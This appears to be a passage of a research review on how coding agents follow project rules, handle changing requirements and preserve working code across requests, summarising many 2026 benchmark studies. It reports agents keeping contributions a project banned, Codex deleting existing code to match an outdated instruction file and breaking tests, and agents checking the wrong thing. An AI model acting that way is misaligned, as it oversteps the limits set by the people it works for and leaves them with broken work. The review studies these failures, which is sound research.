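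The message after the run was much more effective, but mainly for rules that required agents to add something to the work. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in one of 25 valid runs before the message and every time after it. Its disclosures improved less, partly because it sometimes named another company's model as the author. When the message asked agents to withdraw a banned contribution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. Yang and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for completing tasks and rarely for stopping, though they did not test this.

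In the experiment, the person giving the task wanted a fix, but the ban came from the project, a conflict that doesn't arise with most user preferences. An agent that kept its contribution disobeyed the project but did what the user asked. It might respond differently if the same user had said both "fix this" and "stop if it means changing the storage format". The rules that reserved a step for a human are the closest test of this, but each agent had only nine or ten valid runs with them, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate as high as 33.6%.

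"No new libraries" falls between these types of rule. It forbids the easiest solution, but the agent can still finish the job. If the agent has already built its fix around an outside library, however, obeying the rule means undoing work, which the agents in this study were least likely to do. A check that blocks the installation beforehand avoids this. Yang and colleagues likewise advise projects to enforce bans outside the agent, for example with an automatic test that blocks the merge.

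### Newer models and outdated rules

Newer models seem to follow ordinary rules more often, though few studies compare them under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in the same harness. GPT-5.5, the newer model, ran the required checks more often (92% versus 4%) and disclosed the use of AI more often (40% versus 17%), but was no more likely to withdraw banned work. McMillan's results are less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 complied less often than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 (54.9% versus 67.7%). Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a later version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, and that figure excludes runs in which it asked a question and wrote no code.

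The most recent models in this group of studies had the highest compliance rate, even though the rules they followed were out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for reporting messages while every module used Python's logging system. When Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol added a feature to each project, they followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Each convention was the file's rule in some projects and the code's existing practice in others, so the models' own habits can't explain the result.

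This is strong evidence against the idea that current agents generally disregard their context files. But it doesn't mean that compliance has risen from about 60% to 90% since the earlier models, because the rules concerned code that the agents had to write anyway, and following them is easier than remembering to add an extra comment.

In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Claude Code left the old code alone and mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but it still usually followed the file. That choice is defensible, because a file that disagrees with the code might describe a convention the team is moving towards. The agents couldn't tell whether the file or the code was current, and they couldn't ask because they ran unattended.

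Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, giving existing code precedence over documentation when the two disagree. The agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, reported the conflicts in every run and passed all the tests. The sentence would be a mistake for a team that was changing its conventions, since the agents would keep copying the old ones. Someone still has to keep the file up to date, and many teams don't. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after adding them.

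## What happens when the user changes the specification part-way?

Xu and Wu's agents couldn't tell whether an instruction file was out of date. An assistant faces the same difficulty in a conversation whenever the user changes their mind. A message can remove a requirement even though it makes the conversation longer, as when the owner of the expense tracker writes "forget the yearly report".

An assistant therefore has to work out which earlier requirements a new message replaces, and keep the rest. When the user switches the tracker's output from CSV to JSON, the tracker should write only JSON, still in alphabetical order.

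Added requirements don't call for this judgement, and current agents handle them fairly well. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 frontier models on 61 programming tasks in which the requirements only accumulated. Agents completed 51.6% of the tasks when they received the requirements in stages, compared with 40.3% when they received them all at the start. The staged agents had more turns to work in, and the researchers left out requests for anything that already worked, so each request revealed that something was still missing or broken. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that agents fail simply because requirements arrive gradually.

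In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved about half of 75 tasks when given a full specification, but only about a quarter when a simulated user revealed the requirements over several turns. The simulated user started with a vague request and mixed new requirements with corrections and revisions, so the study can't separate the effect of changing a requirement from the effect of revealing it late.

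### How a requirement can end

*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes replacing an instruction, revoking it, letting it expire and suspending it temporarily. For example, if a user has asked for reports in JSON and then says, "Just this once, send the report as a PDF," the JSON requirement is suspended for one turn and then applies again. An assistant that mistakes the exception for a replacement will keep producing PDFs.

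Yang also separates *omission*, which is breaking a requirement that is still active, from *residue*, which is acting on one that isn't. Tests of the active requirements only detect omission. For example, if the tracker writes the JSON report correctly but also leaves a CSV file beside it, every test of the JSON report passes.

Residue can be hard to define, though. If the user withdraws the instruction "no new libraries", an assistant that keeps using the standard library has done nothing wrong. Yang excluded such prohibitions from the measure of residue.

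### One specification, several histories

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents could work out the active requirements from a conversation. For each of five changes from real Python projects, it used several conversations that ended with the same requirements. An agent that identifies those requirements correctly should pass the same tests whichever conversation it reads.

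Let *M*ₜ be the set of active requirements after message *t*. If the message deactivates the requirements in *D*ₜ and activates those in *A*ₜ, then

*M*ₜ = (*M*ₜ₋₁ \ *D*ₜ) ∪ *A*ₜ

where the backslash means "without". A further set, *P*, contains the requirements that stay in force throughout. The final specification consists of *P* and the last *M*ₜ.

One of the five changes comes from Tracecat, an automation platform that looks up secrets such as passwords and access keys. Its final specification has two requirements that the conversations vary:

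- *r*: if a required secret is missing, raise the error `SecretNotFoundError`.
- *p*: if an optional secret is missing, return the default value that the caller supplied, or `None`.

In the direct version, one message activates both, so *M*₁ = {*r*, *p*}. In another version, the user first asks for an older behaviour, *o*, which gives *M*₁ = {*o*}. The second message replaces it, with *D*₂ = {*o*} and *A*₂ = {*r*, *p*}. The result is

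*M*₂ = ({*o*} \ {*o*}) ∪ {*r*, *p*} = {*r*, *p*},

exactly as before. An agent that accumulated requirements would end with {*o*, *r*, *p*}, which it can't satisfy, because *o* and *r* conflict over what happens when a required secret is missing. Now suppose the user states *r* in one message and *p* in the next. Nothing is deactivated, and *M*₂ is again {*r*, *p*}, but an agent that obeyed only the last message would implement *p* alone.

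Wu and colleagues wrote five core histories for each task, listed in the table below, and two controls. One control rephrased the direct message, and the other added neutral messages to it until it was as long as the cancellation history. Two reviewers checked that a human could recover the right requirements from each core history. They found four of the duplicate histories ambiguous, because repeating some requirements could suggest that the others no longer applied. The researchers rewrote these four before the experiment.

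The agents used seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and GPT-5.4-Mini, each in two harnesses. None of the seven was among the strongest models of late 2026. Each of the 14 configurations attempted every version of every task three times, starting from a fresh copy of the project.

Wu and colleagues grouped the runs into *blocks* to compare the histories. Each block contains five runs of one configuration on one task, one for each core history. The direct run succeeded in 100 of the complete blocks, and the last column shows how many of those blocks had a failed run under each of the other histories.

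| History | What the user does | Average success | Failures in the 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | States the final requirements once | 78.8% | – |
| Duplicate | States them, then repeats them | 75.8% | 19 |
| Split | Introduces them in separate messages | 77.7% | 11 |
| Override | States an old requirement, then replaces it | 81.1% | 8 |
| Cancellation | Adds a temporary requirement, then withdraws it | 80.3% | 13 |

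On average, the agents did about as well with the four other histories (78.7%) as with the direct one (78.8%). But in 35 of the 100 blocks, the agent failed with at least one of those four. In one Tracecat block, for example, the agent passed all five tests after the direct history, but after the override history it kept the old behaviour and failed the test for a missing required secret.

### Could chance explain the 35 blocks?

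Agents produce different code from one run to the next even when their instructions are identical. Suppose an agent that has succeeded once fails 10% of the time on later attempts, whatever the history. The probability that at least one of four further attempts fails is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

which is almost exactly the share that Wu and colleagues observed.

After one direct run succeeds, a 10% chance that a second would fail is plausible. About 21% of direct runs failed. The chance of failure after a success would also be 21% if every configuration were equally likely to fail every task, and zero if each configuration always passed or always failed a given task. The real rate must lie between the two. The four other histories in the 100 blocks had an average failure rate of just under 13%, which is also in this range. The 20-minute limit on each run caused some of the variation. When the researchers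 doubled the limit for 41 runs that had timed out, 26 of the 32 they could score succeeded.

Comparing direct runs with each other would settle the matter. The researchers ran the direct version three times with every configuration, so they could have counted how often one attempt succeeded and another failed. They used their controls only to compare average success, and acknowledge that this gives no baseline for the 35 blocks.

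Wu and colleagues don't attribute the failures to changes in the specification, and their data give little reason to. If such changes were the cause, override and cancellation should have produced the most failures, but duplicate, in which the user changes nothing, produced more than either. Average success with override and cancellation was also slightly higher than with the direct message. The two controls had lower average success than the direct message, by 3.1 points for the rephrased message and 4.0 for the longer one, although both differences could be due to chance.

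The experiment was too small to show that revision is harmless. With only five tasks, the 95% confidence interval for direct success runs from 64% to 90%. Technical problems removed 276 of the 1,470 planned runs, leaving 127 of 210 blocks complete. The experiment also used histories designed to isolate possible causes, so it can't show how often real users change their minds.

### Withdrawn rules that still have an effect

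Random failure is less of a problem if no model would follow the withdrawn rule by accident. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) told models to include several empty functions with particular names in a short Python program. The user then withdrew the demand for one function before the model wrote anything. If that function still appeared, the withdrawn demand had influenced the code.

The small model Qwen3-8B wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs with two demands, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code, never wrote it in about 600 programs each. With eight demands, seven nearly identical ones were still active, so Qwen3-8B may simply have been continuing a pattern.

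Zhu removed the problem by replacing the conversation with a list of the active requirements. The withdrawn function then appeared in none of 2,968 programs, although 7% to 11% of the replies had formatting faults that prevented the checking software from reading the code. Smaller changes helped less. In a separate comparison, a one-sentence note saying that the requirement no longer applied reduced the rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, and a note saying what to do instead reduced it to 4.7%.

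A correct list of the current rules may not be enough if the model has to write the list and then act on it. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, to write out the current rules before each reply. These were formatting rules, such as word limits and bullet points, which users added, changed and withdrew over four to eight turns. After training, the model's list was fully correct in 92% of turns with familiar kinds of rule. Yet the model still followed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11.0% before training.

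Varshney and Yadav argue that training a model to obey rules also makes it more likely to obey withdrawn ones. They then trained their model on pairs of replies, most of which had one reply that followed a withdrawn rule and one that didn't, and the rate at which it followed withdrawn rules fell to 4.2%. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem with active rules. They could repeat a rule in a plan and still break it.

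Mentioning a withdrawn rule can also make a model more likely to follow it. Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a correct list of rules, and it followed 8.4% of the withdrawn ones when the list contained only active rules, but 33.3% when the list also named the withdrawn ones under a "do not follow" heading. Zhu's note about a withdrawn demand did help, but in both studies a list without the old rule worked better than one that mentioned it. This is a reason to delete an outdated requirement from an agent context file instead of adding a line to cancel it. The evidence comes from small models, and Zhu's results suggest that the precaution may be unnecessary for stronger ones.

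### When code already follows the old requirement

Wu and colleagues' agents and Zhu's models read the whole conversation before writing any code. In normal use, however, the tracker already writes CSV when the user asks for JSON, so the assistant has to change its own earlier work as well as interpret the conversation.

How much trouble a change causes depends partly on what the assistant has already done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by whether the agent can undo them. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and an agent can delete a file it created. It can follow a mistaken email with a correction but can't unsend it, and it can't recover data it deleted if there was no backup. Most code edits are easy to reverse, especially if the project keeps its old versions. For the expense tracker, it is probably harder to decide which lines exist only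 because of the CSV requirement and which the program still needs.

Many requirement changes don't break working code. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), only eight of 72 generated programs failed a previously passing test after the requirements changed. But *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which includes requirements that are later replaced, found that agents often failed to carry out an instruction when working from their own accumulated code, though they could do so from a correct starting version.

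In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how a change part-way through a task affects an agent's success. They saved the agent's files and conversation mid-task, then continued from that point twice, once undisturbed and once with a change. The undisturbed continuation shows whether the agent could have finished from there. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4% of undisturbed continuations but only 24.8% of changed ones. For Claude Fable 5.1 the figures were 62.0% and 18.3%, and all 17 systems did worse after a change.

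Most of this drop can't count as evidence about changed specifications. Revised goals were only one of 12 kinds of change in the experiment, and the others included altered tools, outdated evidence and edits by collaborators. The scoring also became stricter after a change. One run failed partly because the agent hadn't rechecked a source of information after its last edit, even though its code passed the original tests.

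The timing results bear more directly on whether existing work makes a change harder to handle. GPT-6 Astra's rate of success in both continuations was 20 points lower when the change came late than when it came early, and Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower. These drops are consistent with an effect of existing work, but late changes also come after longer conversations, which could also explain them. Several open-weight systems, including those from DeepSeek and Kimi, did slightly better with late changes.

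Huang and colleagues tried to help five of the systems by telling them about the change, giving them an up-to-date view of the project, and finally deleting the conversation from before the change, while leaving the code as it was. Deleting the old conversation brought the largest additional gain in four of the five systems, which suggests that the old text was part of the problem. Together, the three measures raised success rates by only six to nine percentage points, to between 11% and 18%.

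An assistant sometimes follows old text instead of old code. When Codex rewrote code to match an outdated file in Xu and Wu's experiment, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files.

In *Take It From Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test of whether agents can work out which requirements currently apply. They used the histories of 44 real projects, covering software, documents and circuit boards, and asked six agents to take over when the client made a new request. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In one part of the study, the agents read an average of 190 messages and wrote down the state of the relevant requirements after the request. No agent got any of the 312 cases exactly right.

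Exact match was a strict standard, because the agent had to fill in every detail of each requirement as the annotators had. But some of the mistakes were clear. One client asked to move a battery connector to the back of a circuit board. Opus 5.5 correctly listed the earlier layout requirements, including eight mounting holes, then left them out of the updated list in the same reply, even though the client hadn't withdrawn them.

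Wang and colleagues also asked the agents to carry out 37 of the requests and varied the information the agents received. The percentages are averages over the six agents.

| What the agent received | Project builds | Earlier requirements hold | Requested change works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history and the request | 58.6% | 51.4% | 6.3% |
| Only the relevant messages and the request | 47.3% | 40.5% | 3.2% |
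| A correct list of the final requirements | 96.4% | 91.0% | 9.0% |

Cutting the history to the relevant messages made the results worse, but deleting old conversation helped in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Their agents also received an up-to-date view of the project, so deleting old text may help only when the model can get the information it still needs from another source.

The correct list seems to have protected earlier requirements very well, but Wang and colleagues chose projects that already built and met those requirements before the agent started. An agent that changed nothing would pass the checks in the first two columns and fail the third. Claude Sonnet 5, when it had the correct list, scored 100%, 100% and 0%. It may have made changes that didn't work, but we can't tell from these scores whether it carefully preserved the earlier requirements or did very little.

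The low scores in the last column are also hard to interpret. With the correct list, GPT-6 Astra made the requested change work in 13.5% of cases, yet it completed 68.9% of Feng and colleagues' tasks when the requirements arrived in stages. The projects may have been much harder, or the tests may have checked for details that the list left out. The study covered only 37 requests from seven projects, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from changing requirements.

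## Does working code survive a long series of requests?

Wang and colleagues asked agents to take over projects other people had started and carry out a client's next request. The owner of the expense tracker would more likely work with one assistant for weeks and make dozens of requests. For each one, the assistant would change code it wrote earlier and could break something that already works.

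Even a very reliable assistant will break something sooner or later. Suppose each request has a 95% chance of leaving the whole program working, independently of the others, and nobody repairs the damage. The chance that everything still works is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, after eight requests and 36% after twenty. The success rate can therefore fall over a conversation even if the assistant doesn't get worse. The assistant gets worse only if the risk per request rises, for instance because its own code has become harder to change.

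### Models that only chat

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six chat models 542 short Python exercises, most of which take one to three lines to solve. They followed each exercise with the same seven requests: check the inputs, accept numbers written as text, store results for reuse, add a feature, turn the function into a class, add logging, and speed up the algorithm. After each turn they reran the exercise's original tests, which none of the requests should have broken. The models couldn't run code themselves.

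The table gives the average percentage of the original tests that passed. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5 | 63.5 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7 | 49.5 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5 | 24.7 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
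| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 31.6 |

Depending on the model, the last program passed fewer tests than the first in 40% to 73% of exercises. For the stronger models, the damage was usually partial. Among the exercises that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had solved completely at turn 1, 46% to 48% failed at least one test by turn 8, but only 2% to 3% failed every test.

The losses didn't build up steadily. GPT-4o lost 14.3 of its 17.8 points on the first two requests, then only about one more over the next four. Two models regained much of what they had lost by turn 3. This suggests that the risk depends more on the kind of request than on the length of the conversation. However, the requests came in the same order in every exercise, so the study can't fully separate the two.

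Four of the researchers read 384 failures and labelled the cause of each. In 28.6%, a new input check rejected something the original exercise treated as valid, and in 26.6%, new logic conflicted with existing logic. In another 21.1%, the model failed to retain all or part of an earlier constraint. Most of the rest were mistakes from the first turn or programs that had grown too complicated for the model to write correctly.

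Some of the requests may have been unfair. Ma and colleagues used the same wording for every exercise and accept that some turns were unnatural for some problems. For example, if an exercise asks for a function that counts the characters in a piece of text, following a request to convert text such as "12" into a number could break it. The prompts told models to preserve earlier behaviour, but the researchers describe no reference solutions that carried out all seven requests and still passed the tests. The tests also covered only the original exercise, so a program that lost its caching at turn 6 would not have failed.

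The researchers also tried two remedies on DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. The first repeated all earlier requests before each new one. The second ran the tests after each turn and, if fewer passed than before, gave the model the last version that had passed and one more try. The second remedy raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 31.6% to 47.3%.

DeepSeek-V3 also finished with a higher score when the requests were repeated, at 80.1%, but mostly because that run happened to start at 91.2% instead of 87.6%. It lost 11.1 points with the reminders and 11.8 without them, compared with only 3.2 with testing and retries. This fits the finding that forgetting caused a minority of the failures. The improvement from testing and retries is larger than ordinary users should expect, because the method chose between versions using the same tests that produced the final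 score. The owner of the expense tracker would have to write equally good tests first.

*CodeChat-Eval* (Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) used the same 542 exercises but made requests that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Typical ones were "remove comments" and "avoid using recursion" (a function calling itself). The requests came from CodeAlignBench, an earlier dataset that draws on real conversations between developers and language models. Each conversation had an initial request and nine of these refinements, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

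Averaged over eight models, the share of correct programs fell from 82.2% to 53.9% on one set of exercises and from 74.6% to 43.8% on the other. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, ended with 20% fewer correct programs than it started with on one set and 27% fewer on the other. Llama 3.1 8B lost more than two-thirds of its correct programs. GPT-5's code stayed correct for an average of 6.9 out of ten turns before its first failure, counting zero turns when the first program was already wrong.

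Requests that changed the underlying logic did more damage than requests about style or structure, breaking between 7.3% and 34.0% of previously correct programs, depending on the model. According to a language model used as a judge, the models mostly continued to make the changes users asked for, even in late turns, but the judge was right in only 75 of 100 cases that Guo and colleagues checked by hand.

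These two studies are strong evidence that chat models of 2024 and 2025 often broke small programs when asked to revise them. They are weaker evidence about 2026, because GPT-5 is the newest model in either study and most programmers can now let the model run its code.

### Agents that build on their own code

A coding agent can run tests, so it may notice a regression before the user does. *EvoCode-Bench* examines whether this is enough to keep a growing program working. It has 26 tasks of five to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total, and each round is one user request. The agent keeps its files and conversation from round to round.

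In one of the two 15-round tasks, the agent builds a command-line tool in the programming language Go that reads and transforms tables of data. In round 5, the user changes how the tool stores checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has been altered. In round 10, the user replaces the field `blake2b`, which holds the checksum, with two fields, `checksum` and `algorithm`. In round 15, the user changes how the tool computes another set of codes. Each request sounds small, but by the end the agent has to satisfy every requirement still in force from all 15 rounds.

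After each round, hidden tests check the new requirements and all the older ones that still apply. If any test fails, the run stops and every remaining round scores zero. For example, an agent that passes the first three of eight rounds and fails the fourth scores 37.5%. Each agent made four attempts at every task, and the multi-round score gives credit for a round if any of the four attempts passed it.

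The researchers also tested every round separately, in a single attempt, after bringing the program up to date with a correct reference solution. These are the results for the four of the 13 agents with the highest multi-round scores.

| Model | Multi-round score | Rounds passed from correct code | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% | 38.5% |
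| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% | 15.4% |

Opus 4.7 scored 22.7 points lower when it had to build on its own code. The researchers attribute much of this kind of gap to the state of the code the agents had accumulated. But stopping at the first failure would produce a gap even if an agent's own code were as good as the reference solution. Suppose an agent passes each round with probability 0.767, independently of the others. To earn credit for round *i*, it must pass all *i* rounds up to that point, so its expected score over eight rounds in a single attempt is

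(0.767 + 0.767² + … + 0.767⁸) / 8 ≈ 0.36.

This is well below Opus 4.7's 54.0%, but Opus had four attempts. If the attempts were fully independent, the chance that at least one of them earned credit for round *i* would be 1 − (1 − 0.767ⁱ)⁴, and the expected score would rise to about 74%. If instead the agent failed the same rounds every time, the score would stay at about 36%. The real attempts were probably somewhere between these extremes, as is the 54.0% score. Opus 4.7's two scores could therefore occur even if working on its own code added no difficulty.

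The calculation is rough, because tasks vary in length and some rounds are harder than others. The four lowest-scoring agents did worse than even the single-attempt formula predicts. But when the researchers tested rounds separately, agents passed first rounds less often than later ones, and an agent that fails the first round forfeits the whole task.

The researchers also point out that agents starting from correct code could solve 57.0% of the rounds that scored zero in the multi-round test. This share rose from 15.0% in round 1 to more than 80% after round 12. However, agents never attempted most of these rounds in the multi-round test. Each of the 3,657 logged runs stopped at its first failure, so at most 3,657 of the 21,234 zero scores in this comparison can come from a round that an agent tried and failed. For the rest, the comparison shows only whether an agent could have solved a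 round it never reached.

The results by round don't suggest a rising risk either. In round 1, an average of 46.7% of agent and task combinations had at least one successful attempt, and by round 5 this had fallen to 21.3%. Because runs stop at the first failure, this share can't rise within a task. The share of surviving combinations that also survived the next round is more informative. It was 78% in round 2, 74% in round 3, 85% in round 4 and 93% in round 5. Part of the improvement came from weaker agents and harder tasks dropping out, so it doesn't show that the work became easier. But if accumulated code were quickly ruining these programs, we would expect more of the survivors to fail.

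The researchers found that agents failed most often because they hadn't implemented something they were supposed to. This accounted for 87% to 90% of failures among strong, middling and weak agents alike. Regressions made up 11.2% of failures when the user corrected earlier behaviour, compared with 2.4% when the user only added something.

The multi-round score overstates what an individual user can expect, because users rarely run the same conversation four times and keep the best result. By round 3, at least one of the four attempts had survived in 26.9% of combinations, but all four had survived in only 7.7%.

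### After something fails

In real work, when a request fails, the user reports the problem and the assistant tries to fix it. FeatureLoop, Feng and colleagues' benchmark, includes this step. Its 12 models were released or updated between July and September 2026 and are the newest in the studies discussed here. All of them ran in the Claude Code harness, although none is a Claude model.

One of its 61 tasks extends the drawing program Excalidraw. The user first asks for a menu, then for a command that creates a new shape joined to an existing one by an arrow, then for arrows that stay attached when someone drags the shapes. If an arrow stays behind, the user points this out. The agent has two chances to fix the problems in a stage before the user moves on to the next request, and the earlier requirements still apply.

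The table compares results for full specifications, staged requests alone, and staged requests with corrections. It shows six of the models and the average over all 12. The last column covers the version with corrections and counts requirements that worked at one stage but failed a later check.

| Model | Everything specified at once | In stages | In stages, with corrections | Working requirements later lost |
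|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 0 of 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 8 of 55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 1 of 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 10 of 62 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 13 of 46 |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 6 of 33 |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 73 of 642 |

GPT-6 Astra led the version with corrections by only one task, with 44 against 43 for each of four other models, but its record of preserving working code is more impressive. It lost none of the 57 requirements that the researchers could follow. With so few requirements, its true loss rate could still be as high as 6.3%, and the researchers recorded two regressions elsewhere in its runs. Losses averaged 11.4% but varied widely between models. Grok 4.6 lost 28%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost under 2%, a clear improvement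 on V4 Flash, an update released six weeks earlier.

These losses also come from fairly short conversations. Of the 61 tasks, 33 had only two stages, and only 17 had five or more. The results can't show how many requirements GPT-6 Astra would lose over the dozens of requests that the owner of an expense tracker might make.

Allowing corrections raised the average success rate by 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 17.1). The researchers ran each task separately with and without corrections allowed. In 119 cases, a model failed the task when corrections weren't allowed and completed it when they were. In 57 of those, the successful run never received a correction, so the model did better only because it made another attempt.

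Repairs often failed. Of 733 stages that went wrong on the agent's first response, only 113 (15.4%) were fully working after two corrections. Each correction mentioned at most two problems, so an agent with more than that to fix had to find the rest itself. Of the requirements that agents repaired, 20.9% were in programs where another requirement still failed.

The 15.4% recovery rate understates how well agents respond to corrections, because it depends heavily on a few tasks. FeatureLoop continues after a failure, so a fault that an agent never fixes can count again at every later stage. Nine TypeScript tasks, several of them long, account for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents recovered only 14 of these. In the other tasks they recovered 99 of 379, or 26%, which is still low for an assistant that has just been told what is wrong.

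Grok 4.6's work on a chat program, NextChat, shows how a fault can persist. After a correction, the agent repaired the first stage. While working on the second, it introduced an error that stopped the program from running properly. Over the remaining four stages, it added a profile, a status display and a colour theme but never fixed the error. At the end, only one of the six requirements worked.

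Feng and colleagues examined all 263 runs that ended in failure with corrections available, and named such a regression as the main cause in only 13. The most common causes were behaviour that didn't match the request (70 runs) and programs that wouldn't build or run (69). The second group probably includes some regressions, because a program that no longer starts has lost everything it could do before. Even so, as in *EvoCode-Bench*, agents more often failed to finish something than broke something that had worked.

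Being able to run code helped agents less than it might have, because they often tested the wrong thing. In 75.3% of the failed runs, the agent either skipped the check that mattered to the user or tested something else instead. In the expense tracker, an agent might write a new function for yearly reports, call it directly and see the right totals, even though the command the user types still runs the old function.

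Most of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes two of the tested models, Hy3 and Hy4-Preview. Hy4-Preview also wrote the correction messages. These ties are a reason for caution about how the models rank, though they matter less for the overall pattern.

### Code that works but gets harder to change

Tests can only show whether a program behaves correctly, so they may all pass even as an agent's untidy code makes the next change harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this decline directly, using 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, each of which extends the specification. The agent starts with an empty folder and must build on its own code, but it begins a new conversation at every checkpoint, so any decline can't be due to a growing transcript.

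Their first measure of quality, *structural erosion*, is based on *cyclomatic complexity*, which is roughly the number of decision points in a function, such as `if` statements, plus one. Each function has a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose the tracker's parser has one large function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, so its mass is 16 × √100 = 160. Ten small functions, each with a complexity of 2 and 16 lines, have a mass of 8 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 160/240, or 67%. The user then asks the agent to make the tracker read statements from a second bank. If the agent adds four more decisions and 21 lines to the large function, its mass becomes 20 × √121 = 220, and erosion rises to 220/300, or 73%. If the agent instead writes a separate function with a complexity of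 5 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 160/260, or 62%. Both versions could pass the same tests, but the first makes a third bank harder to add.

The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. One such pattern is a loop that builds a list step by step where one standard expression would do.

Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Average erosion fell with each main GPT model and Codex version, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, the lowest of any model. It rose slightly among Claude models, from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

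Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects and found the agents' code 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. This comparison is less convincing than the change over time because the researchers based the verbosity patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents produce, so the measure is more likely to catch agents' bad habits than people's. The main instructions also told agents only to solve the problem and track the libraries they used, without asking for maintainable code.

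The agents' programs often failed their tests as well. No agent completed any of the 36 problems, and GPT 5.5, the best, passed every test at only 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). The researchers made the problems difficult by removing those that leading agents could solve in one go and by using hidden tests that covered special cases the specification didn't spell out. At another 26 checkpoints, GPT 5.5's program passed all the tests for the new features but failed at least one from an earlier checkpoint. These failures may not all be regressions, because some of the earlier tests may never have passed.

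Programs passed the tests of explicitly stated features at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. Later checkpoints may have been harder, so this fall doesn't prove that declining quality caused the failures.

Instructions that emphasised quality made agents' first programs up to 34.8% less verbose, but quality then declined at the same rate as without them, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The instructions also raised the cost of each checkpoint by 12.1% and slightly reduced the number of correct programs.

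## Do assistants change only what was asked?

Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' code became more tangled over many requests. An assistant can also change more than it was asked to in a single request, such as one to fix the expense tracker's March total.

To measure over-editing, researchers need to know the smallest correct fix, which they usually don't know in real projects. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, solved this by inserting the bugs themselves.

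### Bugs with a known fix

Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python functions, about ten lines long on average, from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with solutions and tests. They injected one or two small bugs into each, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a list position that was off by one, and kept a function only if it then failed its tests. The reference repair simply undoes the injected bugs. It never touches more than two lines, and in half the functions it changes a single token. (A token here is one element of Python code, such as a name, an operator or a bracket.)

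Each model received the specification, the buggy function and the request "Fix and complete my function." For every answer that passed the tests, the researchers counted the fewest tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the buggy function into the model's version. They divided this count by the number of tokens in the longer of the two versions to get a distance *d*. If *C* is the buggy code, *G* the reference repair and *M* the model's answer, then

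excess edit distance = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

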